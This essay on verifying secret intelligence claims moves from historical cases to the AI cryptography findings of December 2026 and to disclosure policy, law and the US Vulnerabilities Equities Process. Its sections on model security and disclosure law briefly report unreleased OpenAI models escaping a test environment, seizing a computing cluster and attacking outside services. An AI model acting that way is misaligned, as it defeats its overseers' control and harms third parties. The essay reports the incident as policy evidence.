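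### How intelligence services share conclusions

Under originator control, the intelligence service that produced a report decides who else may see it, even after handing over copies. The third-party rule applies this between countries. If A gives a report to C, C may not pass it to D or quote it in public without A's permission. The main penalty for breaking the rule is that A will share less in future. British ministers warned of this in 2010, when they lost a court case and had to publish a seven-paragraph summary of American intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. Three years later Parliament removed the courts' power to order such disclosures.

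A service can also split a report into a restricted part and a summary for wider use. American agencies call the boundary a tearline, because a recipient could tear off the lower part of the page and pass it on. Suppose A's restricted text gives the precise position of one of B's submarines, the underwater microphones that detected it and the likely error. The summary below the line might give only the patrol area and state that A has high confidence. An ally can use the summary for planning without learning A's method, but it has to trust A's stated confidence.

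Hiding a source can make a good report less believable. Early in the Second World War, Britain disguised decoded German messages as reports from an invented spy called Boniface. Some officers distrusted spies and gave the reports less weight than they deserved.

Passing on a report without naming its source can make one source look like two. Suppose A tells both C and D that B has a new missile, and C, with A's permission, repeats this to D without saying where it came from. D now has two reports and may think one confirms the other.

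### International bodies that can keep a secret

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, is about governments that secretly learn that another state is breaking a treaty. Such a government would like to expose the violation, but the evidence might reveal a spy or show how sharp its satellite pictures are. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international body can solve this problem if it can protect secrets. The government gives the evidence to the body, which analyses it and acts on it without publishing it. The body helps by keeping the evidence hidden, whereas scholars usually credit international organisations with making states more transparent.

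Carnegie and Carson's main evidence comes from the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Before 1991, its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret programme. The agency then became better at receiving and protecting intelligence from its members. Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that the stronger protection led governments to share more intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

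The cause is hard to isolate, because the discovery of Iraq's programme prompted the reform and also gave governments a new reason to share. But the theory fits events in North Korea soon afterwards. Inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States supplied satellite pictures of waste sites that North Korea seemed to have disguised, and in February 1993 the agency showed the pictures to its governing board in a closed meeting. The agency's own measurements also cast doubt on North Korea's account, so the board did not have to rely on the American pictures alone.

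A body that can keep secrets still depends on what governments choose to give it. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, but the United States didn't brief the IAEA about the site until April 2008, when inspectors could no longer see the building intact. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that this arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence. It can also leave an accused state unable to answer the evidence against it. When the IAEA questioned Iran about documents describing alleged weapons research, it did not have permission to give Iran copies of them all, and Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries.

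### Iraq's weapons and Russia's missile

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The account of the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence had passed on reports of its interviews with him but would not let the Americans question him. Powell mentioned other sources who supported the story, but American military intelligence had already judged one of them a fabricator. Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up.

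Outsiders could test some of the American case because UN inspectors were working in Iraq. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Council on 14 February that the activity in one set of photographs might have been routine. The United States also gave the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, a claim President Bush had made in a January speech. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency reported that the documents were forgeries. The evidence inspectors could check therefore already looked weak before the war, but nobody outside a few intelligence services could examine Curveball.

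The United States at first gave much less detail in its case against Russia's 9M729 missile. In 2014 it accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty, which prohibited ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not publicly name the missile until 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it complied with the treaty.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how the Americans thought Russia had cheated. Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Coats described the method but did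 not release the tracking data that would have shown how the United States knew.

Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so outsiders had no inspectors to consult. In January 2019, Russia invited foreign officers and journalists to look at a launcher and a missile container, and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The display could not settle whether that range was true, because nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its container.

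The better evidence was that other governments agreed with the Americans. The Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation with its own information, and NATO's foreign ministers jointly accepted the finding in December 2018. Many European governments wanted to preserve the treaty, so they had good reason to hope the accusation was wrong. In 2003, by contrast, France and Germany remained unconvinced about Iraq. The allies' agreement was not conclusive, since most of them depended heavily on American intelligence. But in October 2025 Reuters quoted a senior Ukrainian official who said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

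In these cases, the amount of detail would have been a poor guide to whether the claims were true. Powell gave the public far more detail than the United States gave about the Russian missile in 2014. It was more useful to know whether anyone with a separate source and a reason to disagree had reached the same conclusion.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 the American government and two AI companies asked the public to take their word about a mathematical finding they were keeping secret. The story reached the public as a rumour. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) describes a 28 November report in The Guardian about significant findings at AI laboratories. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase said the same day that it had seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat. One rumour concerned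 a fast way to factor large numbers, which could have exposed data protected by RSA, a widely used encryption method. Coinbase said that public information did not confirm this rumour.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), a report by the news site Axios, describes conversations between AI companies and the government that began in the summer and went on for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

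On 30 November, while the findings behind the government's warning were still secret, Anthropic published a different result, about the lattice mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Many people mistook it for the subject of the rumours. Outside cryptographers were able to examine the published work, and they found it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

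On 2 December, the NSA (2026) urged the owners of America's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

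The two statements are compatible, though their difference in tone was bound to confuse people. The NSA's own warning was for people who may need to keep secrets for decades, since an enemy can record their encrypted messages now and read them once it has the means. The joint statement was for everybody, including people who wanted to know whether their bank accounts were in immediate danger. The "significant threat" also included quantum computers, which had worried the agency for years.

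Eight large technology companies supported the government's call the same day. Cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti described such a warning from the NSA as "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid". It concerned algorithms in use and was unrelated to the lattice paper. Whitehouse said Britain had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

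Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

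Axios then reported, on 6 December, that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). On 8 December the NSA pushed back on such reports and said that it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had meanwhile said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when". His remark makes it likely that the government intervened in some way, but it does not establish that the NSA asked for a pause.

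| Date | Public claim | Level of disclosure | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November | AI companies have made major cryptographic discoveries | That it exists | Unnamed people |
| 2 December | The discoveries affect some systems in use and add to a "significant threat" | That it exists, with a vague hint of what it affects | The NSA |
| 2 December | They pose no immediate and widespread threat | Roughly how well it works | Three US agencies, after consulting the companies |
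| 3 December | The discovery is "new" and "valid" | That it exists | A British official, after a classified briefing |
| 5 December | The weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the post-quantum standards | Part of what it affects | The two companies that found them |
| 6 December | The companies could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power | Roughly how well it works | Axios, without named sources |

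### What outsiders could work out

None of the official statements named an affected algorithm, but the NSA had to tell people what to replace. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency issued guidance telling operators of sensitive systems to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The agency did not say that any of these methods had been broken.

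Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other clues. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that the popular curve P-256 was broken. If these people were right, the second level of disclosure had leaked within days. Useful advice to defenders tends to cause such leaks because it has to specify where they should act.

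"Broken" can mean something much less alarming to a cryptographer than to a bank customer. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve with ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a sensational result, over 200 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. The companies could have found a real weakness of this kind and still been right to say that the public was in no immediate danger.

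People who could not see the findings could still watch what the insiders did. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive and disruptive, so they probably believe what they said. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, told organisations to speed up their plans "aggressively", but Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030. Britain's decision suggests either that the problem is serious but not an emergency, or that Britain thought its deadlines were already strict enough.

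The NSA's warning is also more credible because it could hurt the agency, which reads foreign communications and has targets who will follow the advice too. But the agency had decided that American networks needed protection, and outsiders cannot tell how much it expected to lose. They also cannot tell whether it already knew of the weaknesses, which Soghoian considers the central question.

### Other people who could vouch for a secret

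A panel of independent experts might be more widely trusted than a codebreaking agency. The Cryptography Incident Review Group appeared on 29 November with 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia. They serve in a personal capacity and advise on disclosure and on responding to breaks in encryption. Otto noted that the group had not explained how it chooses cases, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. A researcher at Anthropic announced the group but said it was independent of the company.

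The group's first case went well. Anthropic showed it the lattice result before publication, and once the paper was out, anyone could compare the group's verdict with it. A series of such cases would give outsiders reason to trust the group's verdict on a result they could not see. But the group gave the public no verdict on the secret findings. Soghoian understands that the people who know about them are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke.

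Secrecy rules could make an international panel harder to use. The NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and would give the agency a first look at significant findings. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work. If so, a panel would either lose its foreign members or never see the most important evidence. Carnegie and Carson's argument suggests the panel would need secure ways to handle secrets and an agreement with the government that let it publish at least a verdict. The panel could also publish a hash of its full report now, to commit to the contents, and release the report later.

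Government AI institutes have an advantage over such a panel because they can run their own tests. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published joint reports. A company can give the institutes private access to an unreleased model, and they can publish a conclusion but leave out the dangerous details. But their access has largely depended on the companies' cooperation, and a company that dislikes a published result may grant less access next time.

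According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly, and it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. An agency that makes such decisions in secret may prevent harm, but outsiders cannot learn from its judgement or dispute it. The NSA can also use new ways to break codes, so it is not neutral about whether to reveal them.

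Developers can also check one another's claims. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A competitor has the knowledge to spot an exaggerated claim and would probably want to expose it. But it would also want to copy the method, so the company making the claim has good reason to share only that the capability exists and what it affects. With only that information, the competitor can prepare its defences but can hardly tell whether the claim is true.

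The joint statement of 5 December was weaker evidence than a check of this kind. Each company vouched for its own discovery, and neither said that it had examined the other's. They also did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, though the NSA presumably knows, since both reported to it. If two companies reach the same result separately, that is some evidence that the result is sound, and stronger evidence that a third company could find it.

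### Allies and rivals

The value of an ally's confirmation depends on how the ally reached it. The Dutch government said that it had its own information about the 9M729, so it was a partly independent source. Britain heard about the cryptographic discovery from the United States, so it was not a second source. But if the Americans sent the full mathematical argument, British cryptographers could verify it independently, checking every step without trusting whoever wrote it. They could not have checked a radar track as thoroughly, because they would have had to trust the radar.

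Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the Americans are right about the discovery. If Britain would confirm it whether or not it was sound, the confirmation should leave this estimate unchanged, as a bare announcement would. If British experts have checked the argument, they might confirm 99 per cent of sound discoveries and 10 per cent of mistaken ones. Their confirmation should then raise the estimate to about 98 per cent.

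Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody had checked the mathematics, but it is unclear from Martin's report whether British experts did so themselves. Britain has many capable cryptographers in government and an interest in knowing whether its own systems are safe, so it seems more likely than not that they examined whatever the Americans sent. Whitehouse's statement is therefore decent evidence that the discovery is not a mistake.

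Britain's confirmation is much weaker evidence against deliberate deception, which would worry a rival more. Britain and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In a statement on AI that the NSA posted in June 2026, the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies called themselves "united in our call to action". Britain also depends on American intelligence, and under the third-party rule it needs American permission to reveal what it received. If British experts had found a serious error, they might have told only the NSA, and a rival would hear only the confirmations.

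China, for example, could think of reasons for the Americans to mislead it. A false alarm might make it spend heavily on replacing good cryptography, as the B-1 bomber was meant to make the Soviets spend on air defence. False reassurance might keep it using cryptography the NSA could read. China would also remember that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random number generator. NIST then told people to stop using the generator. China began seeking its own post-quantum algorithms in 2025, so it was already unwilling to rely on American standards.

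A rival would need evidence it could check itself. If the attack were practical, China could generate a new elliptic-curve key pair, send the public key and ask for the private key. A correct answer would be convincing no matter who gave it. If the attack could not yet break a full-sized key, the companies could break smaller ones and perhaps give a zero-knowledge proof of the rest, as Google did for its quantum circuits. Either demonstration would show China which cryptography is affected and roughly how good the attack is, which the NSA and the companies had declined to disclose.

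## How much AI developers should disclose about dangerous capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement of 5 December that they search for weaknesses in cryptography to learn what a model can do before they release it and to give defenders time to act on early discoveries. These reasons don't fully explain why they kept their methods secret. The usual argument for withholding a dangerous finding has three premises: publication would help attackers more than defenders, nobody else will find the same thing soon, and the holder can keep it safe. How well these premises hold varies greatly between findings.

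### Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

An attacker can use a published flaw immediately, but defenders first have to write, test and install a fix. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to its Mythos model, shows how far defenders can fall behind. Within a month the partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* reports that developers had by then patched only 75 of 530 reported issues, and that a serious bug typically took about two weeks to patch. The software company Sonatype estimates in *The AI Vulnerability Storm* that attackers now need less than a day to turn a flaw into an exploit. Publishing the other 455 issues then would mostly have helped attackers.

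Once a patch is out, attackers can work out the flaw from it, so a full explanation helps them less than it helps defenders who want to know whether someone has already attacked them. Other findings reveal problems that nobody can fix quickly. IFP, an American think tank, calls a field "offense-dominant" if defences cannot be ready in time, and gives countermeasures against an engineered virus as an example. A company whose model found a way to make a virus more dangerous would have good reason to keep the details from almost everybody.

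Cryptography falls between these cases. Replacement standards already exist, so a bank can start replacing its encryption without knowing how the attack works. But someone has to determine which systems are vulnerable and whether the replacements are sound. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026) argues that engineers need AI models for this work. His argument supports giving the attack method to more specialists, but it is a weaker reason to publish the method before people have replaced the old systems.

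### How soon others will find it

The best-known study of rediscovery predates AI models that can search for flaws. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 secret exploits from a private research group. The flaws they used stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them each year. These figures may understate rediscovery, because RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, and another intelligence agency that found the same flaw would also have kept it secret. An agency that relied on the figures could therefore overestimate how long it would probably be the only holder of a flaw. A Harvard study from the same year used duplicate bug reports to estimate the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 per cent.

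The findings of 2026 suggest that rediscovery now happens much faster. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography within the same few months, after human experts had studied such systems for decades. This isn't conclusive, since the two companies may have found different weaknesses, and without the exact dates outsiders cannot calculate how long either company was the only one to know about its discovery.

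Other evidence suggests that Mythos gave Anthropic a fairly short lead in finding software flaws. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos scored 93 per cent, only slightly above the existing trend, on a test where three leading models had scored around 80 per cent at the start of the year. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, to find new software flaws. American and British government testers judged Kimi K3 well below the best models, so it will presumably miss many flaws that those models find. One anonymous source in the Reuters report carried by Geo News cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

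Fast rediscovery is a strong argument against keeping a flaw from everybody, but a much weaker one against a short delay. Suppose four hostile groups each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw in any month. The chance that at least one finds it is about 34 per cent in the first month and 72 per cent within three months. If the software's developer needs two months to fix the flaw, three policies have very different results:

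| What the finder does | Average time that attackers can use the flaw |
|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | 60 days |
| Tells only the developer, and publishes when the fix is ready | About 19 days |
| Tells nobody for a year | Nearly 10 months of that year |

The middle policy is best here because the developer works on a fix during the delay. The policy's advantage shrinks if the developer is slow and disappears if the developer does nothing.

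Some findings will stay secret for longer because rivals need more than a good model to reproduce them. To match state A's submarine-finding model, for example, they would also need sonar recordings like the ones it relied on. Rivals can find a weakness in public mathematics without such data, so the second premise is probably weakest for the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

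### Whether the holder can keep it safe

A company can lose a secret through its staff, its computers or the customers who use its model. Before any official announcement of the cryptographic findings, employees and researchers who claimed to have seen them posted vague hints on social media, as The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes. The posts revealed no method, but they alarmed cryptographers and showed foreign intelligence services which companies to target.

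IFP recommends that the government and its research centres agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that the industry has no accepted standard yet. A company may also struggle to contain its own models. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Someone who stole a model like this could use it to try to reproduce withheld findings without seeing the documents that describe them.

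Rivals may be able to copy part of a model's ability without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes large Chinese campaigns to distil American models and the American response, a voluntary 30-day review. Customers could also repeat the discovery by asking a model the right questions. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restricted their models as well as their documents, so that customers and most employees could not easily use the models to develop new attacks on common cryptography.

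According to Grubbs, Anthropic now forbids customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The company expects the new safeguards to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model, but concedes that they may block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory. Because most customers never do such work, safeguards that affect few sessions overall could still restrict a large part of a cryptographer's job. To withhold a mathematical method securely, a developer may therefore have to limit other people's research.

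### The case for disclosure

Defenders often need details to decide what to fix first. A hospital with 500 unpatched programs cannot repair them all in a week, and it can't work out where to start from a warning that AI has found "serious flaws". But it can set priorities if it knows which programs are affected and how badly, even without knowing how the attack works. This argument supports disclosing what a capability affects and how well it works, but it supports publishing the full method only when the people writing the fix need it and nobody can reach them privately.

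Secrecy can also hide mistakes. Intel 471's *How Much Does Anthropic's Mythos Change Enterprise Security* objects that researchers who cannot use Mythos have to rely on Anthropic's conclusions about its own product. Independent reviewers checked some of the flaws reported by Project Glasswing and found that 90.6 per cent of those were genuine. This is a good result, but if the checked sample was typical, a count of 10,000 flaws could include more than 900 false alarms.

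Governments can also make mistakes when they work in secret. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would have held spare keys. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the system, which the administration later abandoned. Castro, who writes for a technology policy think tank, concludes that limiting such research would leave Americans more exposed.

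A company can offer to let people check its claims later, as Anthropic did by publishing hashes of its withheld Mythos findings. The hashes don't help a defender who must decide today whether to believe the company, although releasing a few findings early would make the rest more credible if those few proved accurate.

The objection that secrecy concentrates power is harder to answer. IFP warns that a company could gain large advantages in cyber operations or persuasion if its internal models were far ahead of publicly available ones, though it calls this risk speculative. Developers already exercise some of this power when they decide who gets access. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* says that Anthropic is in practice behaving like a regulator by choosing who may use Mythos and when its findings come out.

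Giving the government control would transfer the power but leave it concentrated. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has proposed that only government institutions and national laboratories might be allowed certain dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption. Altman, who also supports government control over code-breaking research, called it a "huge national security issue". Grubbs fears that the NSA could use such rules to end independent research in cryptography, which he says it has tried to do at various times over half a century. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and academics won't get.

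Publishing dangerous methods would spread the power they give beyond the few people who know them, but criminals would gain it too. Outside oversight of those few people seems a better remedy, provided that the overseers can see the evidence and are free to disagree in public.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, treats disclosure and research as separate questions, though the dispute often conflates them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, because people need time to assess and fix them. It opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest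 in the field, but the companies that made the discoveries cited her argument approvingly.

The reported pause in research is therefore harder to defend than the decision to withhold methods. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic stopped such work in October and Google in November. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A pause of a few weeks might be sensible if a laboratory's security is so poor that its findings would probably leak. A long pause gives rivals time to catch up and leaves defenders no better informed.

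### Delayed disclosure and access for vetted users

Software researchers settled on delayed disclosure after years of conflict with the companies whose products they tested. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer and publishes it after an agreed period. SecPod's *What Happens After Mythos Finds a Vulnerability* explains that Anthropic has people review each finding before it goes to the developer, and that its policy covers developers who don't respond and flaws that attackers are already using. The deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry. If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, though, a fixed deadline will make details of many unpatched flaws public, while a flexible one removes the pressure on developers.

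A developer can also give a dangerous model to defenders before anyone else. About 40 companies had early access to Mythos. In August 2026 OpenAI split its own programme, Daybreak, into Daybreak Blue, for defensive tasks such as reviewing code, and Daybreak Red, for authorised research that includes testing exploits. OpenAI's specialised model completed about 95 per cent of a set of advanced attack tasks, compared with 2 per cent or less for standard models, so a mistake in vetting could give an attacker a lot of help.

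The choice of users is contentious. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit more organisations to Mythos, on security grounds. An essay published by Aspen Digital argues that no company knows enough about power grids, telephone networks and banks to choose well by itself, and that an unexplained choice also gives some firms an advantage over their competitors. The essay calls for public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates them, and who sets and enforces the terms. It was written by employees of Comcast, a telecommunications company that would have a strong claim to early access under such rules. The proposal is still reasonable, because a public list of criteria reveals nothing about any particular flaw.

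Early access is useful only if defenders use the time. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says that early access must come with quick ways to rank and repair flaws. According to an article in Lawfare, keeping a model within a trusted circle for 90 days is unlikely to achieve much. The article suggests that the government first collect basic figures, such as how many flaws each new model finds and whether developers patch them. Those figures would also help decide how long a delay should be.

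### What the law lets developers leave out

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice are all meant to give the public safety reports that don't include instructions for an attack. Most of the California law's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow the California law closely. The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

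| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks | Much the same | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
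| What it tells officials privately | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm |
| What it may remove from public documents | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Much the same | Details that would weaken its safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

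A company that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and must keep the full version for five years. A reader still cannot tell whether a redaction covers a dangerous method or an embarrassing test result, but an investigator could find out later from the full version. The European code goes further, because the EU's AI Office receives the model report without redactions unless national security law requires them. An official can judge at the time whether the company removed too much.

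These rules would probably have let Anthropic and OpenAI handle their cryptographic findings much as they did. The models were unreleased, so California required no public report on them yet, and the companies could have justified redactions on cybersecurity and national security grounds. IFP points to a larger gap in that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its models broke out and attacked other companies. IFP thinks some especially sensitive information should go only to the government, but it generally favours publication.

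Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a company takes a commercial risk if it alone voluntarily reveals sensitive information, and that a legal requirement removes this problem by covering its competitors too. He also suggests neutral auditors who confirm a company's claims without passing on all the evidence. Auditors could be particularly useful for checking redactions, since they could read the full report and say whether the published version is misleading.

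### Government evaluators inside companies

A company's report about itself contains only what the company knows and chooses to disclose. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would still rely mainly on such reports. Companies would publish their safety frameworks, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would require companies to report an internal model that showed, without being asked, that it could substantially speed up AI research.

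IFP wants Congress to go further and place staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) inside the leading companies. They would follow major research projects and see how the company uses its unreleased models. An evaluator working there every day may notice a capability that the company has not tested for or has played down. IFP has recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184 for the centre. Microsoft's Smith has called instead for mandatory government testing of advanced models. This would reveal less about a company's other work, but it would cover only the models and abilities that officials thought to test.

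Embedded evaluators would also learn a lot incidentally, including training methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor. A company would want limits on what they could copy and where they could work afterwards. The agency they report to also matters, because an evaluator from the NSA might find a flaw that colleagues would like to use, whereas CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and does not break codes. IFP proposes making CAISI the centre of government expertise on AI and having the NSA concentrate on the companies' security. This division is sensible, but it would be difficult to maintain for cryptography, where the NSA has most of the expertise.

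### How the US government decides whether to report a flaw

American agencies already have a procedure for deciding whether to keep a software flaw for spying or report it so that somebody can fix it. This is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP, and the White House published its rules in 2017. In outline, it works like this:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to report it or keep it.
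2. The secretariat tells the other agencies on the review board, which include the CIA and the departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury. They have five business days to object.
3. If the agencies disagree, they discuss the flaw and try to reach a consensus. If they can't, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.
4. If the board decides to report the flaw, the government normally tells the developer within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

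The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether the agency could get the same information another way. Green and Long ask similar questions about revealing a clandestine capability, but a software flaw may also expose the government's own citizens to harm.

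ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the only public figures for fiscal 2023. The government disclosed 39 security flaws that year, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years, and did not know how many had been patched. The appendix omits the number of flaws the government kept, so nobody outside can tell whether the review process favours disclosure. Agencies can also exclude some flaws from review. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, explains that Congress receives the number of these exclusions only in a classified report. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone but did not buy the technical details, and then said it had nothing to submit for review.

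### Whether the process could govern findings made by AI

The number of findings is the most obvious difficulty. OpenAI's Linux run produced 948 exploitable flaws, and at its 2023 rate the VEP would take about 24 years to disclose that many. A board of senior officials cannot discuss each flaw, but it could set rules for groups of them. For example, it could require agencies to report every flaw in widely used open-source software unless one of them asks for an exception within a week.

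A deeper problem is that the VEP covers only flaws held by the government, not those held by private companies. OpenAI did not have to ask anyone before sending its Linux findings to the people who could fix them. The NSA has proposed getting a first look at significant code-breaking discoveries, which could change this for cryptography. The agency would learn of a weakness before most defenders did, and the company might have to stay silent while officials decided what to do. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

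The government also has an interest in using the flaws companies find, since the agency that would receive them and run the secretariat would want some for its own work. The cybersecurity expert Melissa Hathaway describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests as AI finds more flaws, in an article highlighted by Schneier (2026) in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Even before AI made the problem worse, there were calls to reform the process. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* offered the Biden administration seven steps to make it more transparent and accountable, and Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposed giving it a legal basis.

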